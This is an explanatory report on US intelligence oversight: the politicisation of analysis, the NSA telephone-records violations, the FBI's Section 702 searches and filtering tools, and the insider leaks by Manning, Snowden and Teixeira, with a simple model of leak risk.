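In January 2025, days after Donald Trump returned to office, his adviser Stephen Miller wanted to know whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, by then a White House official, passed the question to the National Intelligence Council. A yes would have supported Trump's use of a 1798 wartime law to deport Venezuelans. The council concluded that the gang was not acting on the government's orders. Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, pressed the council to "rethink" this. In emails that the *New York Times* published, he asked for the document to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or Trump.

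Gabbard fired the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, in May, a week after the release of the declassified assessment, according to the AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (2025). Her office said the two opposed Trump. A spokesperson described the move as an effort to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims* (2025). In *Letter from Ranking Member Himes to DNI Regarding NIC* (2025), Himes replied for the Democrats on the House intelligence committee that such a serious allegation against career officers needed evidence.

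In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of DIA. Kruse's agency had produced an early assessment that American air strikes in June had damaged Iran's nuclear sites but not destroyed them. Trump had said that the sites were obliterated. Officials gave "loss of confidence" as the reason for the firing, according to Newser's *Hegseth Fires Top Pentagon Intelligence Official* (2025). Warner (2025), in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner*, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test.

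The motive is clearer in the Venezuelan case because Kent put his request in writing. The assessment of the Iranian strikes was preliminary and had leaked, which might have annoyed any administration. But even without knowing exactly why Kruse lost his job, analysts deciding how to word an unwelcome judgment can see that he lost it two months after producing one.

About 20 of the council's people left or lost their posts in 2026, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Supporters of the cuts said Gabbard's office, ODNI, had grown far beyond what Congress intended. Banco and Landay reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (2026) that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the council in 2025, amid tension with Gabbard.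 Policymakers therefore got fewer papers combining the agencies' views on subjects including Iran. Gabbard left in June 2026. The CIA has resumed work on some joint assessments, and her successor, Jay Clayton, has asked some of the departed staff to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

The council still reached unwelcome conclusions. Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, it judged that even a large assault was unlikely to remove the regime. Griffin recounts in *Estimating the estimators* that the administration wouldn't say whether Trump had heard this judgment before he ordered the attack.

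### Standards and an ombudsman

In 2004, Congress responded to the intelligence failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq with a law that requires intelligence analysis to be objective and "independent of political considerations". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence implemented this requirement through Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets nine standards for analysis. Analysts must, for instance, describe how good their sources are, explain how sure they are, separate assumptions from evidence, and consider alternatives. Under these rules, the drafters of the 2002 estimate would have had to tell readers that their case for mobile germ factories rested mainly on one man whom no American analyst had interviewed.

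Analysts can also take complaints to an ombudsman at ODNI. Barry Zulauf, who held the post and later wrote *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (2021), examined the reporting on foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that political appointees had softened the message on Russia, and that some analysts had been reluctant to criticise China's actions because they disagreed with Trump's policies. The administration's complaint that analysts have politics of their own therefore has some basis. Curlee, one of the administration's fiercest critics, accepts that a CIA review in 2025 found real faults in the 2016 assessment of Russian interference, including a rushed timetable and excessive compartmentalization.

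People on both sides have used the standards. In February 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe retracted 19 of the agency's papers or ordered major changes to them. The CIA (2026) said the papers fell short of analytic standards and were not free of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, which had asked for Team B in 1975, had selected the papers. Curlee says that Ratcliffe offered no evidence. Lawfare noted that one of the papers, on women in violent extremist movements, discussed supporters of groups that Trump's own counterterrorism strategy had named in 2018.

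The directive constrains analysts much more than it does directors, who can rewrite it or cite it as a reason to withdraw work. ODNI's ombudsman reports to the same leaders analysts might want to complain about. The CIA's ombudsman surveys its analysts each year, and the share worried about political influence has risen significantly since Trump's return, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026). The survey is voluntary and its results are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many people answered. A bill described in *Senate Report 119-51* would require every intelligence agency to run such a survey and send it to Congress.

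Curlee wants Congress to give the ombudsman an inspector general's protections and a direct line to the intelligence committees. When directors recall a paper, she would also require them to give written reasons and preserve any dissents. Directors could still overrule their analysts, but the committees would learn that they had done so.

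## Limits on the question: searches of NSA and FBI databases

The standards in Directive 203 apply once an analyst has a question to answer. At the NSA and the FBI, a special court and Congress also tried to control which questions people could ask. Limiting who could log in wasn't enough, because both agencies held databases full of information about people nobody suspected of anything, and an approved analyst could still look up a neighbour.

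### The rule on telephone records

From May 2006, American telephone companies gave the NSA a daily copy of their call records, under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government surveillance. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating. The NSA told the court it needed the whole archive to trace terrorists who were hiding their communications. The court agreed, on the condition that analysts follow a strict rule when searching the archive. The public learned about the program in 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders.

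Before searching the archive for a telephone number, such as one found in a militant's address book, an NSA analyst had to show a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with one of the terrorist groups the court had listed. This required facts that would persuade a sensible person, not just a hunch. If an American used the number, the suspicion could not rest solely on activity that the First Amendment protects, such as attending a mosque or writing an angry article. By 2014 the NSA had 22 designated officials who could approve a number.

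The analyst could then search from the approved number, called a seed. The computer returned every number that had been in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, calculated in a 2014 report how many numbers a search could return. If every number had 75 contacts of its own, the first step would produce 75 numbers, the second 5,625 (75 × 75), and the third about 422,000.

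In 2012 the NSA used fewer than 300 seeds, but 300 seeds at 422,000 numbers each would come to more than 120 million numbers, ignoring overlaps. Analysts had to show suspicion for the first search, but the results went into a separate database that they could search without showing it again.

### What Judge Walton found

In January and February 2009, the government admitted to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the NSA had been breaking the rule every day since the program began. Judge Reggie Walton responded with an order on 2 March (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009).

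Most of the daily violations were automatic. The NSA kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Each day a computer compared the list with the incoming call records and reported any matches. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, but only 1,935 had passed the suspicion test. The other 15,900, or 89% of the list, should not have been compared with these records. Analysts were still supposed to have an approved number before they looked any further, which limited the harm. But the reports already showed them whether an unapproved number had appeared in the records, which the rule didn't allow them to check.

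The NSA said some of its staff had thought the rule covered only "archived" data, meaning records already stored in certain databases, and not newly arrived records. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided where and when to store the records, so under this reading it could always have avoided the rule by searching them first. NSA lawyers had also approved the alert process, which resembled how the agency handled intelligence collected under other powers. Walton suspected that the real cause was that the NSA habitually treated the telephone records like everything else it held.

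Analysts also broke the rule in manual searches. During five days in April 2008, 31 of them searched the telephone records without knowing it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the suspicion test. The NSA suspended the 31 until they had more training and released a new version of their search tool that made analysts turn on access to the records deliberately, so the old version had apparently included them by default. One analyst never installed the new version and searched on five more unapproved numbers. Two others used 280 between December 2008 and January 2009, apparently despite the new version and the extra training. In February 2009, staff reviewing the whole system discovered another tool that had been searching on unapproved numbers since May 2006.

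The court knew none of this because the NSA's reports had described a different system. In August 2006 the agency reported that the alert list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had met the suspicion standard. The NSA lawyer who drafted the description had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The people who reviewed the draft meant different things by the same words and didn't realise it. The NSA repeated much the same description in every later report, misinforming the court for more than two years. The agency admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

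Confusion fits the evidence better than a cover-up does. The lawyer asked for corrections, the agency found further violations in its own review and reported them, and PCLOB later saw no sign of bad faith. Still, the confusion was convenient for the NSA, since it let the agency keep using a process it had built before the court was involved. Secrecy probably prolonged the confusion. Some people knew how records moved through the computers, others knew what the court had ordered, and few outsiders knew enough about the program to ask whether the two matched.

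Walton concluded that the NSA had violated the safeguards so often that they had "never functioned effectively". He let the NSA keep collecting the records because the government insisted they were vital, but he stopped ordinary searches. The government had to ask the court's permission case by case. If a life was in imminent danger, it could search first, but it had to tell the court by 5pm on the next business day.

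To regain normal access, the government had to finish its review, show that it had tested its technical fixes, and provide a sworn statement from the FBI director on the program's value. Walton was unimpressed by the evidence so far. In nearly three years the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports, and the government could cite only three preliminary investigations that had begun with them. The court restored normal access in September 2009.

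### The end of the telephone program

In January 2014, PCLOB found by three votes to two that the law did not authorise the program, and recommended ending it. The board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the program had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The two dissenting members considered the program lawful and wanted to keep it with more safeguards.

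That month President Obama limited searches to two steps instead of three and arranged for the court to approve seeds in advance. Congress then ended bulk collection from November 2015. After that, the telephone companies kept their own records, and the NSA needed a court order to request those connected with a particular number. The companies still sent the NSA some records it had no right to hold, so in 2018 it deleted all the records it had received since 2015. It stopped using the system in early 2019.

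### Searching for Americans in foreign intelligence

The longer-running dispute is over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Since 2008 it has let the government collect from American companies the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each person. The government had about 350,000 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the government collects that message too, and officials can later search the collection for the American's name, telephone number or email address.

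The information is useful. According to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained NSA information collected under Section 702. The FBI can search only a small part of the collection, from about 3% of the targets, but it draws most of the controversy because it investigates people inside the United States.

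To search the collection, an official must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and design the search to bring up little else. FBI staff broke this rule on a large scale. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The center, a law and policy institute, wants Congress to require a warrant.

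Some of the improper searches were accidental. Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's main search system included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, and many people searched it by mistake, much as the NSA's analysts had in 2008. The FBI then changed the system so that users had to opt in. In 2023 it began requiring a written reason before any search for an American, rather than afterwards. In April 2024 Congress made most of the FBI's reforms permanent and required prior approval for every such search.

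An agent who wants to look up an American's email address must now write down the facts that justify the search and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer before running it. A lawyer must approve if the American is a prominent religious figure, and the FBI's deputy director decides if the American is a politician or journalist. There is an exception for emergencies. Afterwards, an FBI auditor checks the record, and a Justice Department lawyer checks it again within 180 days.

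People who run improper searches can lose their access. If the cause was negligence, they may have to retake the training and meet with an FBI lawyer before returning to the database, and repeated mistakes can get them moved to a different job. If the FBI suspects deliberate or reckless misuse, such as looking up a romantic interest, it suspends access immediately and investigates. An office's compliance also affects its managers' bonuses and chances of promotion.

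### Counting the searches

The official totals come from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) and its earlier editions. Each year runs from December to November.

| Year | FBI search terms for Americans | Changes that affect the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | First official total without duplicates |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Written reason required before a search, from September |
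| 2024 | 5,518 | Prior approval required by law, from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI began counting uses of a filtering tool |

These are numbers of different search terms, not of searches or people. If three agents look up the same email address ten times, the FBI counts it once. If one agent looks up an American's name, passport number and two email addresses, the FBI counts four. Batch searches, which run many terms at once, inflate the total. If a batch has one term for an American and 49 for foreigners, the FBI counts all 50 as terms for Americans.

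The older totals look much larger because they include repeated searches. By that count, the FBI made about 3.4 million searches for Americans in 2021 and 204,090 in 2022. Without duplicates, the 2022 figure is 119,383. The totals of 3.4 million and 7,413 are therefore not directly comparable.

Totals can mislead even when they use the same measure. The FBI ran 3,171,012 searches between January and June 2021 but only 223,041 over the next six months, after it changed the default setting, which is a drop of 93%. But one user had run almost all of the first-half searches in a few huge batches, looking for possible victims of a Russian cyber operation. The new setting probably prevented many accidental searches, but the 93% fall doesn't show how many.

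### Fewer improper searches, or fewer searches?

PCLOB's 2026 report is the most detailed public account of how the reforms have worked. The board's staff wrote the report, and the board never voted on it because only one member was left. President Trump had removed three others, all Democrats, in January 2025.

The staff found that 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans from April to November 2024 followed the rules. If the same rate held for the 7,413 searches in 2025, about 111 broke them. The rate for the first full year after the law changed was slightly better, at 98.66%, and would put the 2025 figure at about 99. In that first full year, 99.3% of searches met the main test of being likely to find foreign intelligence, so about half of the failures were procedural.

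This calculation assumes that the 2024 rate held in 2025, that each search term was a single search, and that the searches the auditors saw represent the ones they didn't. The Justice Department now checks every search that the FBI identifies as being for an American, so sampling adds no error there, but auditors can't check searches that the computer never recorded.

One person can also change the figures a lot. Between December 2023 and May 2024, 5.29% of the FBI searches that the Justice Department reviewed broke the rules. The rate would have been 1.61% without the searches of one analyst who had misunderstood the rules.

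PCLOB's staff saw the fall in searches as a sign that the reforms were stopping unnecessary ones, but also worried that agents were avoiding proper ones. Justice Department officials suggested that agents might hold back because the forms are long and need approval, the constant audits are wearing, and agents fear that an honest mistake will damage their careers. Witnesses told the department's inspector general much the same. Neither the FBI nor the department has studied the question systematically, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

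Still, the worry is reasonable, because an agent may be disciplined for running an improper search but will probably never hear about failing to run a useful one. The auditors had thousands of searches to check in 2025, but nobody has a list of the searches that agents decided against. Justice Department auditors also heard that some agents were reading through the collected messages by hand instead of searching them. That avoids the paperwork, but it takes longer and may expose more people's private messages to the agent than a search would have.

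Caution about rules like these may have had serious consequences in an older case. In August 2001 an FBI agent in New York wanted to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, a member of al-Qaeda who had entered the United States. An FBI analyst told the agent he couldn't, because he worked on criminal cases and the information came from intelligence. Two weeks later Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that everyone involved had been confused about the rules, and that the agent could have joined the search. Nobody knows whether he would have found Mihdhar in time.

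The figures for 2025 don't show whether agents have recovered their confidence. The total number of searches rose by 1,895, but much of the increase may have come from lawyers. Searches for material that prosecutors had to hand over in court cases rose from 113 to 1,081, although the FBI did not remove duplicates from the 1,081. Searches on politicians, journalists, religious figures and their organisations rose from 227 to 839. The FBI attributed this rise to operational need and to staff learning how the approval process worked, but said it had not formally looked into the reasons.

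### The filtering tools

In August 2024, Justice Department reviewers noticed a tool the FBI had used since 2014. After searching for a foreign target, an agent could open a menu of everyone who had been in touch with that target, pick a name, and see only that person's messages. The FBI regarded this as sorting the results of an existing search. In February 2025, the department decided that each choice from the menu was a new search because of how the system worked. If the person was an American, the agent should have given a reason and obtained approval.

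The FBI switched the tool off that month and later brought back a version that prompts users for a reason and records each use. Nobody can tell how often agents used the old version, because it kept no record.

Suppose an agent searches for a foreign arms dealer and gets 4,000 messages, 12 of them to or from an American journalist. The agent may read all 4,000 and would eventually come across the 12. With the filter, the agent picks the journalist from the menu and sees the 12 at once. PCLOB's staff thought the risk to privacy was probably minimal, since the filter almost never showed anything the first search hadn't already found. The Justice Department thought most of these searches, though not necessarily all, would have met the standard.

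That is a fair point about the messages, but it leaves out the agent's choice to look at the journalist. To search for the journalist directly, the agent would have had to persuade the deputy director. The filter covered fewer messages than a direct search, but it let the agent single out the same person without asking anyone. The department said it had found no evidence that agents had misused the filter in this way, but it was unlikely to find any because it had no records of how they used it.

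The Brennan Center argues that the filter makes the 2024 total unreliable and that the high compliance rate is also questionable. Goitein (2026), who works on surveillance at the center, told Congress that the real number of searches may be much higher.

The center is right that the total is incomplete, but searches may still have fallen. The filter had been there since 2014, so the totals for 2022 and 2023 also leave out searches made with it. It could explain the whole drop from 57,094 to 5,518 only if agents switched to it in large numbers as the other rules tightened. They had a motive, since the filter required no form or approval, but no public evidence shows that they switched. Some of the rise in 2025 may have come from the FBI starting to count these searches.

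The objection is a bigger problem for the compliance rate. If agents made 5,000 uncounted searches with the filter in a year and one in ten broke the rules, there would be 500 improper searches, more than four times the 111 in the earlier calculation. The official rate would still be 98.5%.

The surveillance court took up the issue again on 17 March 2026, when it approved the Section 702 program for another year. The judge objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). Government talking points obtained by the outlet more mildly described "discreet technical capabilities" that "could present deficiencies". The government had until 16 April to appeal or fix the problem. The *New York Times* reported that the agencies had to redesign the tools, because filtering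 the results of a search for a foreigner down to one American's messages makes it a search for that American.

The ruling is still secret, so it is unclear which tools the judge meant. The Brennan Center, relying on press reports, believes that the FBI had been using a second filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the CIA and NSA had similar ones. If so, the totals for 2025 are incomplete too. The NSA made a similar mistake with the telephone records when it decided that comparing them with an alert list didn't count as searching them. In both cases, people followed the rule for what they considered a search but didn't apply it when a computer did much the same thing.

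### After the law lapsed

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the collection did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they run out. The surveillance court still supervises them. The March approval therefore lets the agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target and will have to show evidence that the target is a foreign power or works for one.

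In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but by 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Democratic supporters of the program were helping with the plan, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably want to reform the law.

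Trust in the people running the program has affected the votes as much as the rules have. Democratic support for renewing the law collapsed in the spring when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, to lead ODNI temporarily, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Some support has since returned. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates refuse to renew it without major reforms.

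Critics most want to require a warrant for searches about Americans, so that a judge would decide instead of an FBI supervisor. Given the history of the telephone records and the filters, their reluctance to let the agencies police themselves is understandable. Intelligence officials reply that a warrant requirement would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following a hunch. Agents often search at the very start of a case to find out whether a tip is worth pursuing, before they have the evidence a judge would want.

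A warrant requirement would suit some searches better than others. In 2025 the FBI counted 3,934 search terms for Americans who were targets or subjects of its investigations, and a judge could weigh the evidence against them. Another 786 terms were used mainly to protect the person, for example by checking whether foreign hackers had broken into a company's email. A hacking victim has usually done nothing that would justify a warrant, so a law would need an exception for these cases, perhaps based on the victim's consent. A warrant requirement also wouldn't have solved the problem with the filter, because agents wouldn't have sought a warrant for something they didn't regard as a search.

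The courts may settle part of the argument. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that in February 2025 a federal court in New York became the first to hold that such searches can require a warrant, and that the case was on appeal in March 2026.

The public still can't read the March ruling on the filters. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government missed a legal deadline in September to declassify it. In late October, Laperruque (2026) argued in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that withholding the ruling was illegal. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued ODNI to obtain it.

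## Insiders who leaked: Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, sent hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic reports to WikiLeaks, a website that published secret documents. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who looked after some of the NSA's computers, exposed the agency's telephone records program by giving journalists secret documents he had copied from those computers. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared secret intelligence with an online chat group. All three had clearances and were allowed to log in, so limiting access to approved people did not stop them.

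### Why so many people could see so much

Access to classified information widened after the attacks of September 2001. The 9/11 Commission found that the NSA had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al-Hazmi, one of the future hijackers, in January 2000. Other agencies could have obtained it on request, but none asked. The commission argued that limiting information to people with a "need to know" works only if officials can predict who will need it. It added that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but never for sharing too little. It wanted to replace the need-to-know culture with a "need-to-share" one.

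The commission wanted to keep some limits on access. It proposed that agencies circulate the facts in a report without the details of how they got them. A reader who needed more could query the system, which would apply access rules and record the query.

Congress ordered wider sharing of terrorism information in the 2004 law that created ODNI, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In 2006 the State Department set up a database of its cables, the written reports that embassies exchange with Washington, and connected it to SIPRNET, the military's secret network, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). SIPRNET had 400,000 to 500,000 Defense Department users. Two senior Defense Department officials, Takai and Ferguson, told the Senate in their *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011) that much of the data on the network had little or no access control. Ferguson said at the hearing,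 "We took a risk," according to Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011).

Kennedy (2011), the State Department's head of management, said in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* that agencies should have decided what to share before asking technical experts to remove the barriers to sharing. The agencies had followed the commission's advice on sharing much faster than its advice on controls.

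In fiscal year 2019, the latest year with a public official count, 4.2 million people were eligible to see classified information and 2.9 million of them had access, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021). The total had peaked at 5.1 million in 2013, the year Snowden left (Aftergood, *Tackling the Security Clearance Backlog*, 2018). About 1.36 million people held Top Secret clearances in late 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*.

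### Three jobs and what came with them

| | Manning | Snowden | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Army analyst in Iraq | NSA contractor in Hawaii, first as a systems administrator, then as an analyst | Network technician at an Air National Guard base |
| Access | War reports, prisoner files and cables on SIPRNET | NSA's internal network and JWICS | JWICS |
| Need for the material | Some of it | Little of it | Little or none |
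| Warning signs | Violent outbursts | Disputes with managers, an entry in a security file | Supervisors repeatedly saw him looking at intelligence |
| How officials found out | A chat partner reported her | He missed work and newspapers published the documents | The documents spread on social media |
| Main changes | Limits on copying files from SIPRNET | More controls on NSA administrators | Discipline for 15 people |

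Manning's job included plotting reports of attacks on maps, so she needed many of the reports from Iraq. The same login also gave her access to reports from Afghanistan, assessments of about 700 prisoners at Guantanamo Bay and a cable about Iceland's dispute with Britain and the Netherlands. She searched for some of this material because WikiLeaks had shown interest in it. She eventually downloaded about 250,000 cables, according to the Army appeals court's decision in *United States v. Manning* (FindLaw).

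The court ruled that Manning had committed a computer crime by exceeding her authorised access to the cables, because she used an unapproved program to copy them in bulk. The judges said that opening and saving each cable by hand would have raised a different question. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Van Buren v. United States*, that the same law doesn't cover people who look up information they are entitled to reach, even for a bad reason. An agency that wants to punish improper questions therefore needs its own rules.

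Snowden got his access through his work as a systems administrator. His job included moving large numbers of files between NSA servers, so his copying set off no alarm. He also used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' storage drives, and persuaded several colleagues to let him use their credentials. In March 2013 he took a job as an analyst with another contractor, which gave him access to more documents. This account comes from the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents.

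The review is hostile to Snowden. The committee interviewed neither him nor his colleagues, relying instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues. Barton Gellman, a journalist who had received some of Snowden's documents, called the published summary "aggressively dishonest" in an article carried by Common Dreams (2016). The review claims that Snowden never earned a high school equivalency diploma, but acknowledges in a footnote that an associate of his reported seeing official records of it. The review is more reliable on how the NSA's computers worked, because the committee's staff visited the site and the findings embarrassed the agency.

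Teixeira maintained the computer network for a unit that handled intelligence. He needed access to JWICS, the network for Top Secret material, but he didn't need to read about the war in Ukraine. The Air Force inspector general found that the unit had blurred this distinction by encouraging technicians to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. This made it harder to challenge a technician's interest in the intelligence itself. On night shifts, a technician could be alone for hours in a room full of Top Secret material, and nobody monitored what people printed.

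A restricted AI advisor depends on technical staff in jobs like those Snowden and Teixeira held. An administrator has to move, back up and repair files, and on many systems anyone who can do that can also read them. The people who draw up an access list may include the officials who will use the answers but forget the technicians. Ultra had the same problem, since the men who ran the cipher equipment at a headquarters saw messages that most of its officers could not. But they handled a few messages at a time and worked in a small unit.

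Agencies can prevent the staff who maintain files from reading them, for instance by encrypting the files and giving the keys to someone else. They can also require two people to approve a large transfer. The House committee thought that requiring two people for transfers to portable storage, and disabling portable storage for staff who didn't need it, would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him entirely.

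### What supervisors noticed

Manning's supervisors had reason to worry about her. In December 2009 she overturned a table of computers during a counselling session, and an officer restrained her because he thought she was heading for a weapons rack. Her supervisors could have filed a report that might have cost her the clearance, but they decided she needed counselling. Paul Adkins, her master sergeant, testified that the unit needed analysts and that another soldier had already stayed behind after a heart attack (Los Angeles Times, *Army neglected to address Bradley Manning’s instability, defense says*, 2013). Officials told CBS News that an Army inquiry found serious leadership failures and gross negligence in supervising her.

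Manning's lawyers emphasised these episodes to seek a shorter sentence. The outbursts were a good reason to get her help and perhaps to take her off duty, but they were weak evidence that she would leak, because many soldiers in war zones are in distress and very few of them leak documents. According to Fox News' *Army pressed on why it kept trusting Manning*, Captain Casey Fulton, an intelligence officer, testified that nobody could watch analysts constantly and that the Army had to trust them.

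The warning signs about Snowden were scattered across several organisations. The CIA, his former employer, put an entry in his security file shortly after the NSA had checked it, and the NSA received no alert. In 2010 the CIA refused him access because of this entry, but he went on to work for the NSA in Hawaii. Investigators who renewed his clearance in 2011 never spoke to his CIA supervisors, and the only character references they interviewed were his mother and his girlfriend. In 2012 a fellow administrator asked why he was storing so much data, and accepted his answer that it was for work.

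Teixeira's supervisors had the best evidence, because they saw him breaking the need-to-know rule itself. In September 2022 they caught him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop. The next month he asked such specific questions at a briefing that they ordered him to stop digging into intelligence. He declined their offer to help him train for an intelligence job. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him reading material unrelated to his work.

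The inspector general found that three people in Teixeira's unit knew they had to report him to security officials and deliberately did not. Some feared that the officials would overreact. If any of them had come forward, the leak would probably have ended several months sooner, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. A milder first response, such as suspending his access for a week while someone checked his searches, might have made them more willing to report him.

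No monitoring system caught Manning, Snowden or Teixeira. Manning confided in Adrian Lamo, a hacker, who reported her in May 2010. Snowden's employer started looking for him on 3 June 2013, when he failed to return from leave, and reported him to the NSA on the day the first article appeared. The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation* describes how Teixeira's documents spread from a closed chat server to Twitter and other networks. A spy who passed the same documents to one foreign government might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

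### What the agencies changed

By March 2011 the Defense Department had stopped about 88% of its SIPRNET computers from copying files to discs or portable drives. It also planned to issue smart cards to 500,000 users so that it could tell who was reading what. Takai and Ferguson warned that although such controls could keep a financial analyst away from intelligence, a general intelligence analyst would still need an enormous amount of it.

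The State Department removed its cable database from SIPRNET. It considered a replacement that would let cleared staff search for cables but see only details such as the subject line, then request the text through their own agency. Staff would still learn that a relevant cable existed, which would preserve much of what the 9/11 Commission wanted. Senator Collins (2011), in *Statement of Ranking Member Susan M. Collins*, warned against a "knee-jerk retreat" from sharing.

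Defense officials also started monitoring SIPRNET for odd behaviour, and said that knowing about the monitoring would deter people from "willful mischief", according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012). Five months after that article, Snowden began copying files in bulk from other networks.

The NSA responded to Snowden's leaks with a list of improvements, including two-person controls and fewer administrators. In August 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with special privileges or fully introduced technology to monitor them. After Teixeira's arrest in April 2023, the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the commander of his wing. The Air Force gave his group's intelligence work to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines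 15 members* (2023).

### How the risk grows with the list

A simple formula shows why the length of an access list matters. Suppose each person on the list has the same chance p of leaking in a given year, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's. The chance that one person keeps quiet is 1 − p. The chance that all n people do is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

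If p is 0.1%, the chance of a leak within a year is about 4% for a list of 40 people and 63% for a list of 1,000. The chance also grows with time, reaching about 33% over ten years for the list of 40.

In reality the risks are unequal. On a list of 1,000 people, for example, 990 ordinary readers might each have a 0.01% chance of leaking in a year, and ten overworked administrators might each have a 1% chance. The chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Removing 500 of the ordinary readers would cut it to about 14%, but preventing the ten administrators from reading the files would cut it to about 9%. Removing the readers would also take access away from 500 people.

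The risks aren't independent either. Everyone in Teixeira's unit worked under the same lax supervision, and one of Snowden's colleagues remembered him defending Manning. If people tend to leak in the same circumstances, the formula overstates the chance of at least one leak, but several leaks at once become more likely. In the extreme case where 1,000 people always act together, the chance of any leak would be 0.1% instead of 63%, but if one person leaked, all 1,000 would.

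The formula also doesn't measure harm, so one page posted by an airman counts the same as a leak of 1.5 million documents. Even if an agency can't give fewer people access, it can limit how much each person can take.

### Estimating the chance that one person talks

Nobody knows the true value of p, but the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate it in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to show that a huge conspiracy, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon have come out. He used three secrets that did come out: the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed, the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated.

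For the NSA, Grimes assumed that 30,000 people had kept the secret for about six years, or 180,000 person-years. If the chance of exposure had reached 50% by then, p, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, is about four in a million. The Tuskegee study gave a similar figure, but the FBI case gave one about 60 times higher.

Critics found a mathematical mistake in the original article, and the journal published a correction. Some of its curves showed a fall over time in the chance that a secret had ever come out, which is impossible. The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Grimes included only secrets that came out, which tends to make p too high. It is also doubtful whether the Tuskegee study was a secret at all, since its doctors had published their results in medical journals. For the NSA, he counted the whole workforce, most of whom probably knew nothing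 about the programs, which makes p too low. If only 300 people had known, the same calculation would give about four in ten thousand.

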